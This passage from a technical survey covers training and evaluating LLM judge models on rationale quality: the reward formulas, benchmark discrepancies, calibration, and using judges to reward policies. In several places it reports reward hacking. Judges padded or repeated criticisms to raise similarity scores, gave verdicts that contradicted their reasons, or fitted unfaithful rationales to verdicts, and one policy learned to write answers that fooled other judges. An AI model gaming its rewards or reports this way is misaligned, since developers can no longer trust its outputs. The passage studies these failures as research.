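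$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ matches}]$$

P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human one. Suppose humans gave four reasons and the judge lists five, three of which match. If the matches come first, second and fourth, the reward is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4 = 0.69. If they come third, fourth and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. The judge therefore learns to list its important reasons first and leave out padding.

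Wang and colleagues also trained the RationaleRM judge without the verdict reward. Because nothing rewarded correct verdicts, the judge began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasons. Giving RM-NLHF partial credit for good reasons after a wrong verdict lowered its average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 63.4% to 62.8%. The similarity of its critiques to human critiques also stagnated or declined later in training.

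The judge can also exploit the similarity measure. When Wang and colleagues scored critiques by recall, which doesn't penalize extra points, the RM-NLHF judge learned to add more criticisms. Training reward rose, but benchmark accuracy fell. Switching to F1 stopped this for a while, but in long runs the judge began repeating the same criticism many times. The team then told the checker to look for repetition before comparing the critiques.

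### When nobody wrote down the reasons

Most preference datasets have no human critiques. Of the 164,062 pairs in RM-NLHF's training data, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 (22%) have them. In the team's tests, giving the bonus on those pairs and a verdict-only reward on the rest did worse than using a verdict-only reward on every pair. The team attributes this to conflicting reward signals.

Their solution is a second model, MetaRM, that predicts the reward where there is no human critique to compare. It is a copy of the judge with the output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. MetaRM reads the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, and learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the reward calculated from the human critique. On a pair without a human critique, a correct verdict earns

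$$R' = 1 + \max(0,\ \hat{R}_{\text{meta}} - 1)$$

A correct verdict gives the judge a reward of at least 1, whatever MetaRM predicts. If MetaRM predicts 1.3, the reward is 1.3, but if it predicts 0.8, the reward is still 1.

Before reinforcement learning, MetaRM trains on eight sampled judgments for each HelpSteer3 pair. A fixed MetaRM became steadily less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training, so the team updates it at every step on the pairs with human critiques before using it to score the others. Using MetaRM alone, without the verdict check, gave unpredictable results. Over seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge improved slightly, from 55.5% to 55.8%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge fell from 63.6% to 61.4%. On RewardBench 2, the Llama judge dropped from 52.0% to 35.6%.

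A single number tells the judge that its critique is poor but not what is missing from it. *EnGRICH* therefore learns rubrics from the human critiques. It trains two helpers on 12,000 pairs with critiques and then uses them on 48,000 pairs without. A rubric generator lists the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A verifier marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score is

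$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose the rubric has four points and the critique matches two. If it omits the other two, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. If it omits one and gets the other wrong, the score is 4/7, or 0.57, because a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 + λq, as in RM-NLHF. EnGRICH subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small bonus stays small even when every verdict is right.

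The rubric also helps when every attempt at a pair fails and ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal. EnGRICH picks one failed judgment at random and shows the judge the rubric with the verifier's marks, but not the label. The judge then writes a new assessment. If the new verdict matches the label, the assessment replaces the failed one and GRPO can reinforce it. However, when all attempts disagree with a label, the label may be wrong, and a successful revision then trains the judge to argue for the worse response.

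The rubric generator continues to train alongside the judge. It writes several rubrics for the same pair, and each is used to score the same set of critiques. A rubric gets a higher reward if it ranks critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. On pairs with human critiques, it must also reproduce the finer ranking given by a rubric based on the human critique. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the full method averages 70.3% over seven benchmarks, while plain GRPO, which uses no rubrics, averages 67.4%. Freezing the rubric generator after its initial training lowers the average to 66.7%, below plain GRPO. Using the rubrics only on pairs with human critiques gives 67.4%, the same as plain GRPO, which is consistent with the trouble RM-NLHF had with mixed rewards.

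A model can also write reference explanations when they are scarce. R-Align, a 2026 method by Lai and colleagues, uses a "meta-judge" to check whether a judge's reasoning agrees logically with a reference explanation, which may be human or synthetic according to Sun and colleagues. Synthetic references are easy to produce, but a judge trained with them learns to agree with another model's reasons, which may have the same faults as its own.

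### Checking reasons without human examples

A reason can be sound even if no annotator thought of it, so STEP-GRM and DeCert (Sun et al.) check the judge's claims directly.

In STEP-GRM, the judge writes criteria for the pair, decides for each criterion whether A wins, B wins or they tie, and then gives a final verdict. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, the probe, sees the prompt, both responses and a single criterion, and makes its own decision on that criterion. It never sees the other criteria or the judge's final verdict, so it has no overall choice to justify. Chen and colleagues train the probe on examples from a much larger Qwen model and then freeze it, so the judge and the probe can't drift together. The total reward is

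$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + R_{\text{criteria}} + 0.2\, R_{\text{format}}$$

where R_criteria is the share of criteria on which the judge and the probe agree. Suppose the judge correctly chooses A and awards A all four of its criteria, while the probe awards two to A, one to B and calls one a tie. The judge earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. If it had called the criteria as the probe did, it would have earned 2.2. Unlike the methods based on human critiques, STEP-GRM gives credit for good criterion verdicts even when the final verdict is wrong. A wrong verdict with full agreement on the criteria earns 1.2, the same as a right verdict with no agreement at all.

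Because the judge chooses its own criteria, it could stick to ones that are easy to judge correctly. To counter this, Chen and colleagues teach the judge from reference rubrics written by the large Qwen model. The judge first writes an evaluation without seeing the reference rubric. It then recalculates the probability of each token with the rubric in its prompt, and training gives most weight to the tokens that the rubric makes more likely. Without this step, the judge still judged 63.4% of matched criteria correctly, but the match between its criteria and the human ones fell from 35.3% to 28.8%. This is lower than before reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the judge were drifting towards easy criteria.

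DeCert treats a rationale as an argument for the verdict and gives it three scores:

- **Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A checker compares each claim with the evidence it cites and with the claims it builds on. No claim can score higher than the weakest claim beneath it.
- **Coverage** measures whether the rationale deals with the issues that matter. Another model lists up to six important differences between the responses without seeing the rationale. The score is the share of these that the rationale addresses, weighted by importance.
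- **Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support works with fixed weights for each kind of task. For code and science, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If the rationale settles some criteria and leaves others open, the margin of support for the verdict is

$$B = \sum_{k\,\text{settled}} \omega_k d_k - \sum_{k\,\text{open}} \omega_k, \qquad S_{\text{decision}} = \frac{1+B}{2}$$

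where ω_k is the weight of criterion k and d_k is 1 if the criterion favours the chosen response, −1 if it favours the other and 0 for a tie. Every open criterion counts against the verdict, as the worst case. Suppose a judge chooses A and establishes that A is better on correctness and instructions. The margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so A wins whatever the truth about completeness and clarity. If the judge establishes only correctness, the margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Everything it has shown favours A, but it hasn't shown enough.

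The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a rationale that fails completely on one of them scores zero. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Response B gives about five minutes because it divides by 3,600 where it should multiply. Two judgments both choose A, but only one identifies the mistake in B's conversion. The other describes "about 5 minutes" as factually correct and prefers A mostly for its presentation.

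| Judgment | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the conversion error | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Accepts the wrong answer | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Sun and colleagues train with DPO, not GRPO. For each pair of responses, they collect three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts are wrong, they use the best judgment as the preferred example and the worst as the rejected one, ranking any judgment with a right verdict above any with a wrong one. If all eight verdicts are right, they pair the judgments with the best and worst reasons, provided the scores for those reasons differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training examples come from these all-correct cases. A reward based only on verdicts could not have used them, because both judgments in each example have the right verdict.

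### What the remedies add to accuracy

Each of the teams compared its judge with one trained on verdicts alone:

| Method and base model | Test | Verdicts only | Reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| RM-NLHF, 7B | Seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| STEP-GRM, Qwen3-4B | RewardBench and RM-Bench | 78.3% | 79.7% |
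| DeCert, Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| DeCert, Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| EnGRICH, Qwen3-4B | Seven benchmarks | 65.9% | 69.2% |

Most of the gains are between one and four points. The average for RM-NLHF is calculated from its seven separate scores, not taken from the paper, whose printed average of 64.8% would make the gain look nearly twice as large as it is.

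On HelpSteer3, DeCert raised its Llama judge's position-consistent accuracy by 14.8 points, from 45.2% for the untrained model to 60.0%. Supervised training on good judgments, some of them from GPT-4o, had already raised it to 54.1% before DPO. Adding the examples in which every verdict was right is a better test of supervising reasons. Compared with outcome-only training, these examples raised the same model's position-consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. These gains are still useful for a method that never trains on swapped responses.

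Results from other laboratories are less encouraging. To compare other methods with its own, *EnGRICH* retrained two judges with the rewards from RationaleRM and RM-NLHF. Over seven benchmarks, plain GRPO averaged 65.9% with Qwen3-4B and 67.4% with Gemma. RM-NLHF's reward averaged 66.3% and 67.2%, and RationaleRM's averaged 65.9% and 66.6%. RationaleRM's reward needs human critiques, so it was trained on only 12,000 pairs, compared with 60,000 for plain GRPO, and equalling plain GRPO with Qwen3-4B is respectable. RM-NLHF's reward did not have this limitation and still added almost nothing. A team retesting rival methods has little reason to tune them carefully, but the large gain on JudgeBench still needs to be replicated.

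The evidence for better reasons is stronger than the evidence for better verdicts. In EnGRICH's Gemma judge, 17.1% of correct verdicts had unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% without the reward for critique quality. DeCert's judge had never trained on human reasons, but it scored 26.2% on RationaleRM's checklists, compared with 22.1% without the examples in which every verdict was right. The RM-NLHF judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while a judge trained on verdicts alone used 1,633 and relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". The extra checking made each of RM-NLHF's training steps 26% slower at 7 billion parameters and 17% slower at 32 billion.

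### How far to trust the checkers

All of these methods rely on language models to check the reasons, and these models make mistakes. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested several models on them. When the models judged the soundness of a critique by themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When they compared its core arguments with those of a human critique, the figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. RM-NLHF uses GPT-5 mini with human critiques, so about one in seven of its rewards for reasons may be wrong, though with only 49 examples the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

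Methods without human critiques have to do the harder version of this task, though they split it into smaller questions. Sun and colleagues tested DeCert's scores by deliberately damaging 2,000 judgments. The overall score fell in 90% of cases when they invented evidence and in 92% when they reversed the verdict, but in only 67% when they removed key issues. It also fell in 21% of cases when they merely added true but irrelevant details. DeCert's weak point is checking whether a judgment covers the important issues. GPT-4o mini, which lists those issues, found only 29% of the ones that human annotators had identified in 500 examples, and only 32% of the issues it listed were among theirs. A judge trained against such a list can lose credit for leaving out issues that people didn't think important.

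STEP-GRM's probe has a different weakness. It learned from a larger model's evaluations, which contained criterion verdicts and a final choice. If that model skewed some of its verdicts to fit its choice, the probe learned from the skewed verdicts too. Even so, with the 4-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy was higher with the trained probe (79.7%) than with an untrained probe of the same size (78.5%) or an untrained one eight times as large (78.9%).

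Human reasons are also an imperfect standard. RationaleRM's checklists keep only faults, so a judge gets no credit for finding a strength in the better response. In one conversation, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 left this off the checklist as extraneous. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair, its first, third and fourth reasons matched all three points on the checklist, but its second mentioned Douglas Hurd and matched nothing. Under RationaleRM's training reward, that list would earn (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81, and deleting the remark about Hurd would raise it to 1.

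Even the advertising example depends on interpretation, because the user wrote "count limit 100" without saying what to count. The annotators took it to mean characters in each slogan, and three of A's four slogans are too long under that reading. But all four slogans together contain only about 65 words, so a judge that counted words would lose credit for a reasonable disagreement.

Wang and colleagues found that two checkers, Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, gave almost identical rationale consistency scores (R² = 0.98), which shows that the matching step is stable. Their agreement can't be used to detect omissions from the checklist, because both checkers worked from the same one.

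### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A rationale is faithful if it gives the reasons that led to the verdict, whether or not those reasons are good. A judge could choose B for its length, then write that A omits the product's name. That reason would be true, relevant and the same as the annotator's, and it would earn full reward under every method described here, even though it played no part in the choice.

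This is a practical worry. In the failed attempt to reward reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts inconsistent with its reasons, so the reasons evidently didn't determine the verdicts. Rewarding both reasons and verdicts makes them agree more often, but the judge may be fitting its reasons to a verdict it has already reached instead of basing the verdict on them. STEP-GRM's probe makes this harder, because a judge that awards every criterion to its preferred response loses reward whenever the probe disagrees. However, a judge could still pick a winner by some shortcut and then fill in each criterion honestly.

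Sun and colleagues come closest to testing this. They made small edits to one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed too. The untrained Llama judge updated its assessment of the issue in 64.5% of cases, and the DeCert version in 88.9%. The share of rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. The trained judge's reasons therefore depend more on what the responses contain, but the test doesn't show whether its verdicts depend on those reasons. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish faithfulness.

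A more direct experiment would keep the responses fixed and change the judge's reasons before it gives its verdict. Suppose a researcher rewrote o3-mini's remarks about headings and emoji to favour response A. If o3-mini still chose response B, it is very unlikely that the original remarks decided the verdict.

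## Testing a judge before using it

A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still fail on hard questions, or score well on every benchmark and still make a policy worse. Six tests, starting with the cheapest, catch many of these problems before they reach a policy:

1. Compare the judge's verdicts with human preferences on prompts it did not train on.
2. Break the results down by domain and by criterion.
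3. Run every pair in both orders.
4. Repeat the comparison on hard pairs, where the worse response looks better.
5. Check whether the judge's confidence matches how often it is right.
6. Train a small policy with the judge and have people assess the policy's answers.

### Agreement with people

The first test needs response pairs labelled by people like the judge's eventual users. Using more pairs gives a more precise estimate of the judge's accuracy. If a judge is right on 75% of 500 pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 71% and 79%. With 2,000 pairs, the range narrows to 73–77%.

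The untrained base model should be given the same test, because the trained judge's score alone doesn't show whether training helped. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with an outcome-only reward. The model's accuracy on two-response comparisons from RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, but its accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 72.9% both before and after training, even though the training data included HelpSteer3's training pairs.

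Judges with similar average scores can also differ widely between domains. Chen and colleagues compared a version of JudgeLRM built on Qwen3-8B with their own STEP-GRM judge of the same size. Their overall scores on RM-Bench are close, at 74.4% for JudgeLRM and 75.7% for STEP-GRM. But JudgeLRM scores 86.4% in mathematics and 54.2% in chat, while STEP-GRM scores 73.4% and 71.2%. JudgeLRM would therefore be the better choice for a mathematics tutor but a poor one for a general assistant.

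Testing a judge on each criterion requires separate labels for each one, because the overall winner of a pair may be the less accurate or the less safe response. HelpSteer3's written comments supply some of these labels, but not for harmlessness, because its developers filtered out unsafe prompts. A harmlessness test also needs innocent questions that sound dangerous, or a judge that always prefers a refusal will score well. A judge that assesses each criterion correctly may still weigh them badly, so the test should include some pairs in which the more helpful response is the less safe one.

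Running both orders gives the position-consistent accuracy and shows how many verdicts depend on order, but it can't reveal mistakes that a judge makes both times. Hard pairs help reveal them, especially when a program can verify the label. One set in RewardBench 2 adds instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which only one of the four responses follows. The best model in the benchmark's published results scored 66.3% on this set and 98.4% on a set about staying on topic. Scores on hard pairs don't predict everyday accuracy, because such pairs are rarer in ordinary use. A developer also shouldn't compare judges on pairs that one of them has already failed, since that judge is bound to do badly.

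### One judge, two sets of scores

Published scores are no substitute for these tests, because they depend heavily on how the researchers ran the benchmark. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter judge scored 81.0% on JudgeBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench. Sun and colleagues, who developed DeCert, ran the public version of the same judge and got 43.7% and 69.8%. The RationaleRM paper by Wang and colleagues also lists 81.0% and 85.7%, but those figures come from *GRAM-R²*, not from a second measurement.

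On JudgeBench, part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. Sun and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, while the original paper describes its measure as accuracy against the labels. The two papers also average differently. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding pairs. The original paper's 81.0% gives each domain equal weight, while Sun and colleagues' 43.7% gives each pair equal weight. Weighting pairs equally in both raises the original result to 84.9% and widens the gap from 37 points to 41.

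The both-orders rule explains at most 15 points of this difference, leaving at least 26 unexplained. A judge that is right on 84.9% of pairs in each order is wrong on 15.1% in each. In the worst case, those errors all fall on different pairs, and the judge is still right in both orders on about 70%.

This calculation might not hold if the original test used a single fixed order, because the judge could have done much worse in the other one. But its accuracy there would have to be 59% or lower. On HelpSteer3, GRAM-R²'s accuracy was about 73% in one order and 75% in the other, calculated from Sun and colleagues' figures. Harder questions could bring out a stronger bias, but a 26-point difference between orders would be surprising.

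On RM-Bench, both papers report ordinary accuracy averaged over four domains, so neither the order rule nor the averaging explains the gap. A second judge, RewardAnything-8B, shows a similar pattern:

| RM-Bench domain | GRAM-R², original paper | GRAM-R², run by Sun and colleagues | RewardAnything, in the RationaleRM paper | RewardAnything, run by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 76.0% | 68.6% | 76.7% | 68.1% |
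| Mathematics | 89.8% | 63.1% | 90.3% | 69.8% |
| Code | 80.6% | 54.2% | 75.2% | 55.1% |
| Safety | 96.2% | 93.3% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Average | 85.7% | 69.8% | 83.1% | 71.7% |

Both judges lose 20 points or more in mathematics and code, but their safety scores change little. This suggests that differences in how the two groups ran the tests caused the drop, rather than a faulty copy of GRAM-R². Shorter reasoning would produce this pattern, because reasoning helps most in mathematics and code. A prompt unlike the ones the judges trained on might also produce it. Neither explanation has been confirmed, and most of the gap on both benchmarks remains unexplained.

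The choice of average can change which judge ranks higher. The RationaleRM paper puts its best judge ahead of GRAM-R² on JudgeBench, by 82.0% to 81.0%, but the first figure weights pairs equally and the second weights domains equally. RationaleRM leads by 85.1% to 81.0% when both figures weight domains equally, but GRAM-R² leads by 84.9% to 82.0% when both weight pairs equally.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a judge trained with GRPO, warns that its pairwise RM-Bench scores are not directly comparable with those of scalar models. A scalar model scores each response once and reuses that score in every comparison, while a pairwise judge evaluates each pair separately. Anyone comparing two published scores should therefore check the prompt, the limit on reasoning, the number of votes, how each evaluation handled response order and ties, and how it averaged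 the results.

### Reasoning judges, scalar models and frontier models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test than RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on the new test. It has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Outside the ties set, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

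The ties set contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good judge scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives right answers, such as red and green, similar scores. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 ties prompts count as much as the 495 prompts on staying on topic.

Lai and colleagues use RewardBench 2 as a set of two-response comparisons, which gives much higher scores. The 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scores 88.5% in their test and 70.1% in *Skill-RM* (2026). These results are compatible, because a judge that prefers the correct answer to a single wrong one 88.5% of the time would prefer it to three wrong ones about 69% of the time if its errors were independent.

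*Skill-RM* compares the main types of judge in one table, from which these rows come:

| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| RationaleRM, 30B | Reasoning | – | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | Reasoning | 70.1% | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| RM-R1, 32B, DeepSeek base | Reasoning | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |
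| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 64.7% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 64.9% | 73.1% | 59.8% |

Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model trained on 26 million preference pairs, is a quarter of RM-R1's size and scores 9 points higher on RM-Bench and 13 points higher on RewardBench 2. Reasoning judges had appeared to overtake scalar models in 2025, when RM-R1 scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for the older Skywork scalar model. RationaleRM's lead on JudgeBench is only two points, which may mean little because JudgeBench scores vary so much between papers. For example, the RM-R1 judge that scores 56.1% here scores 78.8% in the RationaleRM paper.

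The prompted models in that table date from 2024. Lai and colleagues tested newer ones, here with trained judges for comparison:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, as pairs | PPE, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 93.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 92.6% | 64.7% |
| R-Align, 14B | 76.3% | 92.0% | 65.7% |
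| RM-R1, 32B, chain of rubrics | 75.1% | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not trained as a judge | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |

The best prompted model leads on all three tests, but R-Align's 14-billion-parameter judge, which is trained on reasons as well as verdicts, performs about as well as the other two prompted models. The two 32-billion-parameter judges from 2025 do no better than a Qwen model less than half their size that wasn't trained as a judge. Stronger frontier models have appeared since, so prompted judges are probably further ahead now. Their main drawback is the price of running a very large model for every comparison.

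Scalar models score highly, but developers don't always choose them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that works from rubrics, and that Kimi K3's developers use a judge that writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers can use a calibrated judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. Calibration also matters for training when the reward is a probability.

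Two measures are common. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2, \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

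Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts. It is 90% confident in five of them and gets four right, and it is 60% confident in the other five and gets three right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$$

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 3(0.4)^2 + 2(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.205$$

Suppose a second judge also gets seven out of ten right but reports 70% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, which is perfect, even though its confidence is the same for safe and doubtful verdicts. Its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than the first judge's. A developer should therefore report both measures.

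The share of votes across several judgments, half with the responses in each order, gives a more informative probability than the one a reasoning judge assigns to the letter A or B. The judge writes its rationale first, and the rationale usually determines the verdict, so the letter's probability is often close to 100% whether or not the verdict is right.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added output layer that gives a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing a rationale. They asked it whether an answer to a mathematics problem was correct, listed the options in both orders, and averaged the results. They then fitted a two-parameter correction on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. The correction lowered a raw probability of 80% to 71%.

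They used this probability as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. For comparison, they trained a second policy using the same Qwen model's confidence, read from its ordinary token probabilities and given the same kind of correction. On the answers the policies wrote during training, the new judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, while the comparison judge had an ECE of 0.141 and a Brier score of 0.106.

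Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the two policies scored 76.8% and 75.5%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.5 to 3.1 points. In 57% of groups, the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, so more accurate probabilities could make little difference.

Calibration also depends on the kind of problem. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems the policy usually failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. On code, 74% of the answers it rated above 90% were correct. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled coding answers reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. A developer should therefore check calibration separately in each domain.

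The training experiment covers mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but does not cover human preference. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each training condition only once, and they work for FuturixAI, which built the judge. On RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2 had better Brier scores than the new judge when both used the same calibration labels.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

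Current evidence suggests that a reward model's benchmark scores only loosely predict how well it will perform in use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores track performance well in best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They were a weaker guide to PPO training, where results could fall sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. The highest-scoring reward model may therefore be the wrong one for a given policy.

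Accuracy is a flawed test of a judge partly because it counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few even help. For example, misranking two answers that the policy almost never writes may not matter, but overrating one it writes often could make the policy worse. Weighting mistakes by the harm they do usually improved the match with training results, but the correlation could still be weak. A benchmark that resembles the judge's intended use may predict results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on individual users' preferences, reports a closer match with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks.

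Judges with nearly identical benchmark scores can lead to opposite training results. Lai and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with two judges from the table above, the untrained Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter *Reward Reasoning Model*, whose accuracies differ by less than a point on all three tests. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with *Reward Reasoning Model* collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. *Reward Reasoning Model* gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. This comparison can't establish that unsound reasons caused the collapse, because the two judges differ in other ways too.

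A small training trial is worth running before using a judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor's design is a good example, because they changed only the reward between runs and included a run with random rewards. That run raised the MATH500 score from 72.2% to 72.8%, so training by itself explains little of their judge's gain. They also evaluated one saved policy twice and got 74.85% and 73.90%, so a developer should treat a one-point improvement in a single run as noise.

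*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that testing the final policy is circular if the judge that supplied the training rewards, or a closely related model, also grades it. It recommends using an unrelated judge, human labels or a checkable task instead. Human labels are the safest option for open-ended writing, since a policy in an experiment at Meta and Yale learned to write answers that also fooled other judges.

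Even a careful trial covers only one policy, one set of prompts and a limited number of steps. The reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, so people should compare answers from several points in the run, not only the end.

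## Using the judge to train another model

A judge that has passed its tests can supply the rewards for training a policy with GRPO, the same method used to train the judge. Because these rewards come from a language model rather than from fixed labels like those used to train the judge, the policy may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses over hundreds of training steps.

### From verdicts to rewards

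With a pointwise judge, the score can serve as the reward. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, whose judges score answers from 0 to 9, use the expected score to separate answers that would otherwise tie:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\, p(x)$$

where p(x) is the probability that the judge assigns to score x. If the judge gives 60% to a score of 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 6, the reward is 7.2. This probably helps less with a reasoning judge, because the rationale usually settles the score before the judge writes it.

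A pairwise judge needs something to compare each answer with. One option is the rest of the group, with the win rate as the reward:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins of answer } i}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71. The rewards average one half, not zero as Liu and colleagues write, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The error doesn't affect training, since GRPO subtracts the average. But the average stays at one half however good the answers become, so the training reward can't be used to tell whether the policy is improving.

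If the judge compares every answer to a prompt with the same anchor response, written in advance by another model, the average reward rises as the policy improves. The anchor has to be about as good as the policy's answers, because a policy that always wins or always loses learns nothing.

A knockout tournament avoids comparing most pairs of answers. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer one point for each win, so among eight answers the champion gets 3 points, the losing finalist 2, and the four first-round losers 0. It shuffles the answers, repeats the knockout several times, adds up each answer's points, and rescales the totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0.

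*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, from Gnani.AI, arranges 16 answers in a ring and compares each one with the next. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appears first in one comparison and second in another, which offsets position bias, but its reward depends heavily on which two answers are next to it.

The table shows how many times the judge must run to reward eight answers.

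| Reward | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| Score for each answer alone | 8 |
| Comparison with a fixed anchor | 8 |
| Comparison with neighbours in a ring | 8 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 |
| Win rate over all pairs, in both orders | 56 |

The number of verdicts matters because a reasoning judge writes a lot for each one. The most thorough judge that Liu and colleagues trained writes about 980 tokens per verdict. For a single prompt with eight responses, it would write about 7,900 tokens to score each response once and about 27,000 to compare all 28 pairs. Training a policy with their pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one.

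Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, tested it on Deep Research Bench, and measured the cost as well as the results. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompted with a rubric for each question, both supplied the training rewards and graded the test.

| Reward | Judge calls | Training hours | Score after one epoch | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
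| Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |

The number of calls doesn't reliably predict training time. Training with a single knockout took five times as long as with pointwise scoring, even though a knockout needs one fewer call. Each comparison includes two long reports, and later rounds can't start until earlier ones finish. The policies may also have learned to write more.

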